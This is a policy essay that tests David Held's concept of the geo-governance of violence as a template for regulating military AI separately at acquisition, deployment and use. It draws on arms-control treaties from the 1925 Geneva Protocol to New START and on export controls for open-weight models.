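# Separate rules for acquiring, deploying and using military AI: Held's geo-governance of violence as a template

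## What Held meant by the geo-governance of violence

In *Global Transformations* (1999), a study of globalization, the British political theorist David Held and his colleagues Anthony McGrew, David Goldblatt and Jonathan Perraton defined the geo-governance of violence as the "formal and informal international regulation of the acquisition, deployment and use of military force". It includes arms-control treaties, the laws of war and looser understandings between governments about what arms they will sell to whom.

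Armed forces now acquire, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI) software that recognises objects in drone footage, ranks possible targets or steers a weapon towards one. Governments that want to restrain it could write separate rules for obtaining such software, placing it with troops and employing it in an operation. Under this stage-by-stage regulation, each set of rules would have its own trigger and its own means of checking compliance. The 1999 definition by Held and his co-authors describes what international regulation covers. It does not propose regulating by stage, so anyone who uses its three words as a template for military AI is extending them.

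### Regulation as one part of military globalization

*Global Transformations* is a survey of about 500 pages. By the time Held and Goldblatt (2000) condensed it into a six-thousand-word summary of the same name, a team based at the Open University had worked on it for almost a decade. The book covers one domain of social life at a time, with separate chapters on trade and migration and, in chapter 2, organized violence. It defines military globalization as a process in which military relations among the world's political units spread further and grow more intense. In a review, Badie places the book between writers who think the global economy has made nation-states unworkable and sceptics who think national governments still have the upper hand. *Global Transformations* argues that states are adjusting to a world where domestic and foreign affairs no longer separate cleanly. This thesis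 describes what is happening, and the definition of geo-governance is part of it.

Held and his co-authors divide military globalization into three parts: the war system (the geopolitical order, great-power rivalry, conflict and security relations), the worldwide production and transfer of arms, and geo-governance. The rules of geo-governance concern the other two parts. For example, a rule on who may buy missiles concerns arms transfers, while a rule on where a great power may station them, or on what it may fire them at, concerns the war system.

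In the same passage, Held and his co-authors write that all states are now enmeshed, to varying degrees, in a world military order, and they include global regimes with jurisdiction over military and security affairs among its features. A regime in this sense is a standing set of rules and institutions that states accept for some subject. The passage does not assign separate regimes to acquisition, deployment and use. The plural "regimes" doesn't imply that division, because states can also divide up military affairs in other ways, such as by type of weapon, by region or by the people they want to protect.

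### What the wording covers

In the definition, "formal and informal" covers customs, codes of conduct and political declarations as well as treaties, so a rule can be part of geo-governance without being legally binding. "International" excludes what a state does purely for its own reasons, so a defence ministry's purchasing manual counts only if it implements something the state has agreed with others. "Regulation" includes both rules on how to sell missiles and bans on selling them.

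Held's geo-governance of violence concerns "military force", which is broader than weapons. A state can acquire military force by raising a regiment. Applying the phrase to a missile or a piece of software narrows it to a single capability, which already departs from Held's usage.

The definition uses a single noun, "regulation", for acquisition, deployment and use together. The three terms follow the order of a weapon's life, but this does not imply that states should regulate them in that order, by separate rules or through different bodies. One treaty covering all three would fit the definition as well as three treaties would. A single set of duties running from design to retirement, which advocates of a life-cycle approach want, would also fit.

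### The three stages in the life of a missile

Acquisition means obtaining a military capability by developing, producing, buying, receiving or stealing it. A country that buys two hundred missiles and stores them in a depot has acquired them. The same would be true if its own engineers had built them or an ally had given them.

Deployment means placing a capability with forces, ready for operations. The army takes forty of the missiles to a base near the border, mounts them on launchers and assigns trained crews. The other hundred and sixty, still in their crates, it has acquired and not deployed. (Software engineers also say "deployment" when a company makes a program available to its users. "Release" is the better word for that, because a company may release a model years before any army fields it, or without any army ever doing so.)

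Use means employing a capability in an operation, including to select or recommend targets. A missile is used when an officer orders its launch. If a missile on its launcher also counted as in use because it deters an enemy, people drafting rules could no longer distinguish use from deployment.

These stages are easy to tell apart because a ministry official buys the missile, a commander at a base deploys it, and a crew fires it under orders, each in a different place and on a different date. The missile also stays much the same. Unless someone has rebuilt it, the missile that the crew fires ten years later has the same range and warhead as when the ministry bought it.

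To turn Held's description into a template for regulation, one has to add:

- a decision to write separate rules for the stages, with some reason to think that separate rules restrain states better than common ones;
- an event that triggers each rule, such as a sale, a move to a base or a launch, and so marks where one stage stops and the next starts;
- a way for other states to check that a government is keeping each rule;
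- somebody to apply the rules, whether one organisation for all of them or a different one for each stage;
- the assumption that the thing an army deploys is still the thing it acquired, and that it has not become something else by the time of use.

Missiles meet the last condition so easily that a drafter might never think to write it down. It still matters, because inspecting a missile before purchase tells a government something about the eventual launch only because nothing important changes in between. Weapons treaties have supplied the other conditions in different ways for different weapons, but the 1999 definition supplies none of them.

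### Held's own programme

Held's proposals about violence are separate from the definition. As a cosmopolitan, he believed that every human being counts equally, whatever country they live in, and that law should hold states to this principle.

In *Globalization, International Law and Human Rights*, a lecture at the University of Connecticut, Held (2005) described the history on which the proposals rest. He said that from 1648 to 1945, international law broadly treated whichever government controlled a territory as legitimate, and other states seldom asked how it had gained control. After 1945, a rival standard gained ground, which Held called liberal international sovereignty. Under this standard, a state's authority depended, at least in principle, on human rights and democratic standards.

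Held's first evidence is the laws of war, which he traces from the Declaration of Paris of 1856 to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. He argues that they affect a sensitive part of sovereignty, the relation between a state and its own military. He then considers agreements on particular weapons and concludes that arms control, despite its limitations, has become a permanent feature of international politics. Next he turns to individuals and the tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo. The tribunals laid down that a person must break the law of their own state when it conflicts with international rules protecting basic humanitarian values, unless that person has no real moral choice, as with a gun to the head. Held sees the International Criminal Court as continuing this principle.

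Held sorts this material by whom the rules bind, moving from states to persons. He cites a rule on the use of expanding bullets and the agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in one sentence, as evidence of one trend. This matters for the template because he does not separate acquisition, deployment and use, though the passage was an obvious place to do so if he thought of them as separate fields of law.

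The programme is clearest in *Violence, Law and Justice in a Global Age*, an essay Held wrote for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) eight weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted governments to treat the attackers as criminals and bring them before an international court, either a permanent one or one modelled on Nuremberg. Soldiers could still arrest suspects and break up terrorist networks under United Nations auspices, in what Held called "a robust form of policing", provided they followed the laws of war and human rights law.

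That proposal concerns who may authorise force and under what law, so it applies almost entirely to use. Someone who thinks it is hopeless can still accept the 1999 definition, which describes a kind of regulation that already exists. Regulating each stage separately does not require cosmopolitan law. Ordinary treaties between consenting states would be enough, and informal understandings might be too.

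Held's wider work also offers one argument against separate rules. In *Cosmopolitanism*, Held (2010) complained that the functions of international institutions often overlap and that their mandates conflict. He was writing about global governance in general, but three bodies with three rulebooks for the same weapon would be open to the same complaint unless someone carefully defined the boundaries between them.

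### Shaw's view: order rests on state power

Held treats law as a substantial force in its own right, while the sociologist Martin Shaw puts armies at the centre of the history. In *War and globality*, Shaw (1999) objects that writers on globalization treat politics as a by-product of markets and hardly discuss war. Some economic historians had pointed out that international trade before 1914 was about as extensive as in the 1990s. Shaw replies that trade is the wrong measure, because the world of 1900 consisted of rival empires whose frontiers were always potential battle lines. He argues that the change came when some frontiers stopped being places where states might fight.

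On this account, war brought about the change. The Second World War destroyed or weakened most of the competing empires. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies merged so much of their military and economic power that they no longer considered war with one another a possibility. Shaw calls the resulting conglomerate "the Western state". The Soviet collapse then removed the only rival centre of comparable power. In *Theory of the Global State*, Shaw (2000) likewise argues that the global transformation involves society as a whole, but that upheavals in political and military power are central to it.

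Shaw's position resembles realism but does not quite fit it. In *The Great Globalization Debate*, Held and McGrew summarise realism as the view that the most powerful states create international order and that it collapses when they stop maintaining it. Shaw thinks that states themselves have changed, and he hopes for democratic global institutions that enforce common norms, a hope close to Held's. He and Held disagree about what currently upholds the rules. Shaw describes the United Nations institutions as weak in legitimacy, authority and resources, and he judges that global authority depends too much on the West, particularly the United States.

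If that is right, a weapons regime that the strongest states reject may become law for the states that sign it, but the largest armies will go on as before and nobody can stop them. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, similarly argued in one of its yearbooks that a law-abiding community of states could survive the defection of marginal actors, but faces a profound challenge when the strongest power also resists universally binding rules.

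Held's best counter-example is the International Criminal Court. In 2001 he expected states to establish it with or without the United States, and by his 2005 lecture they had. This supports Held on the founding of institutions, since it shows that a regime can come into being over the objections of the strongest state. But Held also lists American opposition, and the court's dependence on the consent of individual states, among the major hurdles to its successful operation, which supports Shaw on how such institutions operate.

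If each stage had its own rules, the damage from a state's refusal would probably depend on the stage. When a leading producer rejects a rule on transfers, buyers can still find a seller, and the rule may achieve very little. When the same state rejects a rule on use, other armies can still follow it, though they may question restraint against an opponent who has promised none. Shaw wrote when one centre of power dominated, and even then he named China and India among the large states with only weak ties to global institutions. The leading developers of AI work in the United States and China, so a regime for military AI that only one of those governments accepted would have the problem Shaw describes, whatever its legal merits.

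### What is different about military AI

Engineers drew up the missile's design and can explain it. Much current military AI consists of learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

Developers of a program that spots tanks in aerial photographs might collect a hundred thousand pictures and have people label each one "tank" or "no tank". The program contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random, so its first guesses are worthless. For each batch of pictures, the computer measures the error *L* between the guesses and the labels, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes and *η* is a small step size. After many repetitions the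 guesses are good, even though nobody has programmed in what a tank looks like, such as that it has a turret.

Engineers cannot simply read the program's rule, because nobody wrote it. They find out how the program behaves mainly by testing it on new pictures, and their tests cover only the conditions they thought of. If nearly all the training pictures showed tanks in open country, the program may have learned something about fields as well as tanks. A missile can also fail unexpectedly, but an engineer can usually work out its range from the motor and the fuel.

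The finished weights are a file. A model with one billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, and a copy performs exactly as well as the original. Unlike stealing a missile from a depot, copying the file leaves nothing missing. Some developers let anyone download their weights, so nobody needs to steal them, and these models are called open-weight models.

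Systems also change after they are fielded. An update is any change to a system's weights, software, data or settings that can alter its behaviour. When an enemy starts draping nets over its vehicles, the army may collect new pictures and retrain the tank-spotter, which changes the weights. Smaller changes can matter as much. Suppose the program scores each object between 0 and 1 and reports a tank whenever the score passes 0.9. If an operator lowers the threshold to 0.7, the program will report more tanks, and very likely more tractors mistaken for tanks, without any change to the weights. Armies also revise the software in missiles, so the difference is partly one of degree. But an update can reach every copy of a program over a network in an afternoon, and it can alter what an earlier inspection examined.

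Copying, learned behaviour and updating each make a different part of the template harder to apply to military AI. Acquiring, deploying and using a missile were distinct stages because each missile was in one place at a time and had known properties that did not change. Copies of an AI system's file can be in a depot, at a base and in a foreign laboratory at the same time.

Military AI systems also differ in how much they leave to people. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a small aircraft that circles over an area, searches for enemy radar and dives onto any it finds. Engineers can write the rule for recognising a radar signal by hand, so such a weapon need not be a learned system, and many learned systems do not attack anything.

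A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on. The tank-spotter becomes one when an officer receives its reports as a list, with the most promising target first. The missile then fired may be an ordinary one, acquired and deployed under the usual rules for missiles. But the software was in use from the moment it recommended the target, perhaps hours before the launch and in a headquarters far away.

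## How weapons treaties have divided acquisition, deployment and use

Before Held and his co-authors, the international relations scholar Hedley Bull described arms control as restraint on "the level of armaments, their character, deployment or use", a definition that Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* calls classic. The level and character of a state's armaments depend mostly on what it acquires, so Bull's list covers much the same ground as Held's. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The evolution of arms control*, Bailes adds that controls can apply at every stage from production to use, and sees no obvious reason to rank one kind above another.

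Governments have tried most of the possible combinations of rules on acquisition, deployment and use. Several treaties also ban "stockpiling" or "retaining" a weapon, which means keeping it rather than obtaining it. The table lists these bans under acquisition because a stored weapon has not yet reached the troops.

| Treaty | Acquisition | Deployment | Use | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
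| Geneva Protocol (1925) | No rule | No rule | Bans gas and bacteriological warfare between parties | None |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No rule | Bans nuclear weapons in orbit or stationed in space | No rule on nuclear use | Visits to bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies only |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Bans nuclear weapons for all parties except five; bans transfer by those five | No rule | No rule | Inspection of nuclear material in states without the weapons |
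| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans development, production, stockpiling and transfer | No separate rule | Not listed in Article I; the 1925 ban applies | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
| INF Treaty (1987, ended 2019) | Bans production, testing and possession of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Same ban | No rule | On-site inspection until 2001 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans development, production, stockpiling and transfer | Bans military preparations for use | Bans use | Declarations and international inspectors |
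| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Bans development, production, stockpiling and transfer | No separate rule | Bans use | Annual reports; fact-finding missions |
| New START (2010, expired 2026) | No limit on stored warheads | Limits deployed missiles, bombers and warheads | No rule | Data exchange, notices and on-site inspection |

### Use in one treaty, acquisition in another

The 1925 *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, usually called the Geneva Protocol, bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but does not restrict what a state may make or store. It came out of a conference on a different stage, the arms trade, for which governments met in Geneva in May 1925 to draft a convention. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) recounts that the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gases meant for war.

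The proposal ran into two difficulties. First, many war gases also had industrial uses, and nobody could say which chemical shipments counted as arms shipments. Second, an export ban would treat countries unequally. A country with a large chemical industry could obey the ban and still make all the gas it wanted, while a country without one could no longer buy any. The delegates on the conference's military committee agreed almost unanimously that a trade ban had little value unless states also gave up gas warfare. They dropped the export clause, and on 17 June the conference signed a separate protocol on use, which at least applied equally to producers and buyers.

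Some governments doubted that treaties could separate the stages. In 1920, the French delegate René Viviani told a committee of the League of Nations that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture. But the League's military advisers thought limits on peacetime production would not restrain use in war. Zanders attributes some of the advisers' reluctance to their lack of interest in any restrictions on weapons.

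The Geneva Protocol binds its parties only "as between themselves", and many governments joined with a reservation that they would stop observing its ban on using gas towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. Only a government with gas in store could retaliate in kind, so the ban on use depended partly on stocks that the Protocol did not prohibit. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held large stocks and did not use them against each other, and fear of retaliation probably restrained them at least as much as the law did. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with when Italy, a party to the Protocol, used it there in 1935 and 1936.

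Biological weapons made the lack of a rule on acquisition more serious. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, who persuaded the 1925 conference to include them in the ban on use, warned that a state could make them more easily and cheaply than gas, and in complete secrecy. For almost fifty years no general treaty forbade states to make them, and Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all ran biological weapons programmes during that time. The United States signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not accept its ban on use until 1975, when it ratified both the Protocol and the treaty that covered the stages before use.

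That treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, the parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. They also undertake to destroy or convert any they have, and not to help anyone else obtain them. This rules out keeping a stock for retaliation, and most governments have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol. Article I does not list use, because the Protocol already banned it, but the parties agreed in 1996 that the convention covers use as well.

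The Soviet biological weapons programme exploited a gap in the law until the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. After that, the programme breached the convention and continued to grow. In the 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

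On paper, the two treaties together had closed the gap, but they provided no way to check compliance with the ban on acquisition. A fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows a vaccine strain, and the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. States negotiated an inspection system in the late 1990s, but in early 2001 they still disagreed about export controls and how much inspectors could see, and the United States rejected the draft that summer.

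### Every stage in one treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 comes closest to covering each of Held's three terms, acquisition, deployment and use. Article I (*CWC Treaty*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, to use them, or to engage in "any military preparations" to use them. The last clause applies to an army that trains gunners to fire gas shells, even if the shells never leave the depot.

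The drafters also addressed the problem of industrial chemicals, which had defeated the 1925 export clause. Under the general purpose criterion, which Zanders traces to the League's technical committees, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep a drum of chlorine, but the same drum becomes a chemical weapon if someone loads it into a helicopter to drop on a town.

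The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong record on stockpiles. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. But inspectors could only measure progress against what governments had declared. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other states helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later.

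The sarin attack showed that the rule on acquisition had failed. Sarin has no ordinary civilian use, so Syria must have hidden some of its sarin or precursors, or made more. Chlorine is widely sold, and no rule on acquisition could have kept it from a government that also needs it to clean drinking water, so only the ban on use could have prevented the chlorine attack.

Yet the treaty's controls on acquisition helped investigators examine later use. They had samples from the stockpile that Syria gave up, and the sarin from Khan Shaykhun contained chemical traces that matched Syria's own precursor. A treaty that covered only use would not have given them those samples. This is a substantial argument against splitting the stages between bodies that don't share records.

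Rules on anti-personnel mines took decades to cover all the same stages. Project Ploughshares describes how the Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt only with who should clear mines, and a 1980 convention then restricted their use without banning them. The Mine Ban Treaty followed in 1997. All six disarmament treaties that the study examines had weaker predecessors. A treaty that covers one stage may therefore reflect an unfinished negotiation, in which states could at first agree only on conduct in battle.

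In 2025, five members that border Russia or Belarus gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they wanted the option of mining their frontiers against a Russian invasion. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty makes no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

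The combined treaty left the five states little room to compromise because a state must accept all of its obligations or none. Finland, for example, could not return mines to its depots while remaining bound by the ban on laying them. All five still belong to the older, weaker convention on use, which continues to limit how they may lay mines. Separate rules can thus outlast a combined treaty, at least when a government objects to part of it.

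### Acquisition limited for some states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 regulates almost only acquisition, and it sets different rules for two groups of states. The first group is the nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to transfer the weapons to anyone, and all other parties promise not to make or receive them.

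The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the same inequality that defeated the export clause in 1925, yet nearly every state has joined it. In return, the treaty promises access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material rather than finished bombs, comparing a state's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find on site. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that could make one bomb. Producing that much takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, both large and hard to hide, so inspectors can measure the material long before a weapon exists.

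The treaty sets no rule on where the five may put their weapons, which leaves open whether deploying them in another country amounts to acquisition by the host. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several allied European countries. Washington argues that the hosts have not acquired the bombs because American troops keep control of them, while critics object that allied pilots train to drop them.

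A rule on acquisition can do little once a member wants to leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Bailes uses it as an example of a general weakness of treaties, which is that the worst-behaved countries can refuse to sign them or can leave when the constraints become inconvenient.

### Deployment limited by place or number

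A deployment rule lets a state own a weapon but restricts where the state may put it. The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not ban missiles that pass through space on their way to a target or limit how many warheads a country may build.

New START limited numbers. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and Article II, in NTI's *New START Treaty*, set three ceilings for each side:

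- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on or counted for them;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers altogether, deployed or not.

Both countries had met these limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) records.

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each deployed missile. A missile that could carry eight warheads but had three on it counted as three. If the crew removed one and put it in storage, the total fell by one, although the state still owned the same number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty neither tracked nor limited warheads after their removal from deployed launchers. The treaty monitored spare missiles but did not limit their number. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons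 loaded on bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead.

Inspectors checked this at missile bases, where they could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, on a single missile. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but each one needed its own cover so that inspectors could still count them, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Each also had to give notice within 48 hours when a treaty-limited item left a factory, though neither kept permanent observers at the factory gates. Krause notes in *Leashing the Dogs of War* that 22 pages of the treaty's protocol cover the details of inspection.

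All this effort went into the deployment stage, and the stored warheads remained available. Putting them back on missiles is called uploading. Crews can load bombers in days, but adding warheads to hundreds of missiles takes much longer, and inspectors or intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing. Because of that delay, a ceiling on deployment gives the other side warning. If a state could upload everything overnight, its rival would learn little from the ceiling about the force it might face the next morning.

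The INF Treaty of 1987 went further by banning possession of the weapons it covered. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Any such missile found anywhere was a violation, so inspectors did not have to check a total against a limit. However, Krause notes that the treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear warheads or guidance systems, so both kept these components while destroying the missiles.

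That treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of fielding a cruise missile, the 9M729, that could fly further than 500 kilometres. Russia denied this and displayed a launch canister, but American officials replied that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister.

### How New START ended

The two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume them before the treaty ended. In January 2023, the US government declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing to let inspectors back, and three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, an analysis from Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, finds that the warhead limit is hard to monitor without inspections and notifications. In January 2025, the US government judged that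 Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads during the previous year. It probably could not be more certain, because satellite images show silos but not how many warheads each missile carries.

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing New START's ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that Donald Trump at first called the offer a good idea, but Washington sent no formal answer, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. The Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026) quotes a social media post in which Trump called the treaty "a badly negotiated deal". American officials complained that it covered neither Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons nor China.

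Russia's foreign minister said six days later that Moscow would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. This counts as an informal rule under Held's definition, but it came without inspections. Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said then that they should already have started. A month later, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued that the Trump administration would be right to start uploading, which means deploying warheads that New START had left in storage and would exceed the treaty's ceilings.

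On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a common ceiling. The AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

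### Four conditions for regulating a stage separately

These treaties suggest four conditions under which states can regulate one stage without relying on rules for the others. None of the treaties sets out these conditions, and how much each condition matters depends on the stage.

New START's ceilings required objects that inspectors could see and both sides would count in the same way. Inspectors had no warheads to see on bombers, so the parties had to invent a number for each one. The IAEA counts kilograms of nuclear material instead of bombs, which works because a bomb needs a known minimum amount. This approach fails for biological weapons because a few grams of a culture can grow into any quantity. A ban on use doesn't require counting, and the Geneva Protocol sets no numerical limits.

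Missile designs change slowly, so the parties to New START could agree on categories in 2010 and apply them for years. The number of warheads on each missile could change, so inspectors had to keep returning. The 9M729 dispute was about the missile's range, which determined whether it was legal but could not be seen from the outside. Machine-learning systems that receive updates raise both problems, since they can change after an inspection and their capabilities are not visible from the outside.

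States need time to react when a weapon passes from one owner to another, or from a depot to a unit, so the transfer must be slow or visible. Reprocessing plants take years to build, and loading several hundred missiles takes long enough for others to notice. Chlorine moves through ordinary trade, so governments can police only its misuse. An AI model's weights can cross a border in minutes, which leaves states little time to react.

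A ban on use deters a government only if others can find out who broke it. A gas attack leaves residues, victims and sometimes bomb fragments. The United Nations sent experts to investigate chemical attacks during the Iran–Iraq war of 1980 to 1988, and in 1987 it made such investigations a standing mechanism, with the Geneva Protocol as the legal basis. An outbreak of disease is harder to attribute because it may be natural. The Soviet Union blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and that explanation was not refuted for more than a decade.

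A treaty can meet the conditions and still fail. New START met them about as well as any agreement has. The missiles it covered were large and familiar, inspectors had a working method for counting warheads, and both countries reached the ceilings on time. The treaty broke down over the war in Ukraine, which began after inspections had paused, and over disagreements about what a successor should include. Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 because their governments had become more afraid of Russia, although nothing about anti-personnel mines had changed.

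One way to separate technical from political failure is to ask whether a rule would have failed even if governments had wanted to keep it. For New START and the mine ban, the answer is clearly no. For the Biological Weapons Convention it is partly yes, since even an honest government would struggle to prove that its vaccine plants made only vaccines, although the Soviet leaders also chose to cheat. The INF Treaty lies in between. The parties might have settled their dispute over the range of the 9M729 by examining the missile closely or watching test flights, but by then neither trusted the other enough to arrange it. In Syria, investigators identified those responsible, but the Security Council would not act on their findings, and Russia used its veto to end the joint UN and OPCW inquiry.

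Germany's annual peace report, Friedensgutachten's *The new warlords* (2026), blames the present disorder on the decisions of political leaders and denies that the system forced them. It also warns that technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, undermine conventional arms control. Both claims can be true of the same treaty, but the record above supports the first more often than the second.

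Bailes adds the political background that the four conditions presuppose. Cold War negotiators could assume two camps with roughly equal forces and similar fears, and they could treat states as the only actors that mattered. The assumption of equal forces already fails for China, whose arsenal is smaller, and the assumption about states may fail because private companies build and release AI models.

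If the United States and China both wanted a rule on military AI but could not apply it, that would be evidence that software cannot be regulated separately at acquisition, deployment and use. For example, inspectors might be allowed into any building but still be unable to tell which copy of a model an army is running. Either country's refusal to sign limits on military AI would not, by itself, be evidence of this.

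## Acquisition: controlling who obtains systems that can be copied

### Licence, shipment and promise

When a defence ministry orders two hundred missiles from a foreign factory, the exporting country's government must approve the sale. The manufacturer applies for an export licence, stating what it wants to sell, to whom and for what purpose. Before approving the sale, officials usually want an end-user certificate, the buyer's signed promise not to pass the missiles on without permission. Customs officers compare the shipment with the licence at the port, and years later embassy staff from the exporting country may check serial numbers in the buyer's depot. Officials can withdraw their approval until the ship sails, but afterwards they can only rely on the buyer's promise and threaten to withhold spare parts.

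Two international agreements are meant to make these national decisions more consistent. One is the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3. It covers conventional weapons from battle tanks to rifles. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* (Stavrianakis, 2018) explains that a government must refuse a transfer that would break a Security Council arms embargo or be used for genocide or war crimes. Before deciding on any other export, it must assess the risks, including violations of human rights and the laws of war. More than 110 states have joined, including China. Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying.

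The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 is older and looser. Its 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China, agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member then makes its own licensing decisions. The arrangement is not a binding treaty, so it belongs to the informal part of Held's definition. The lists include software. In 2013 the members added programs for operating spyware, and security researchers complained that the wording covered tools they used every day to find flaws. The members narrowed the wording in 2017. A general note exempts software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction, and many open-weight models are distributed this way.

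Some critics think rules like these do harm. Stavrianakis has argued that liberal democracies use the Arms Trade Treaty mainly to legitimise their own sales, citing Britain, a party to the treaty that kept exporting arms to Saudi Arabia and its partners during the war in Yemen. An exporter who has carried out a risk assessment can present the sale as responsible. In the same article, Stavrianakis cites Neil Cooper, who thinks talk of precision has helped make high-tech weapons respectable. Companies that sell targeting software also promise precision, so licensing their products would invite the same complaint. This is a serious political objection, but it doesn't show that more weapons move with the treaty than would without it.

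Stavrianakis also notes that the treaty doesn't cover what governments buy from their own industries. The 1925 conference dropped its export clause partly because of this inequality between states that produce arms and states that buy them. The gap is very wide for military AI, since the American and Chinese armies can get most of what they want at home and would never need a licence for it.

### Obtaining a model without a shipment

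An army can obtain a model without any of the steps that a missile sale requires. The easiest way is to download an open-weight model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published. Meta's licence forbade military use, and Meta called this use unauthorised, but it could not take the file back. Khawam (2026) makes the general point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights. The ChatBIT researchers did not say whether the army had put the system into service, so the case is evidence of acquisition only. Chinese companies have since become the leading publishers of open weights, so a Chinese officer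 no longer needs an American model.

ChatBIT also shows how little computation an army needs to retrain a civilian model. Its developers used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (here, the same as weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. ChatBIT was built on a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Meta trained its models of that size on at least a trillion tokens, which took at least 8 × 10²² operations. If each military dialogue ran to 500 tokens, one pass through all of them would take 6 × 13 billion × 50 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/20,000 of what Meta used. A single advanced chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in under three hours.

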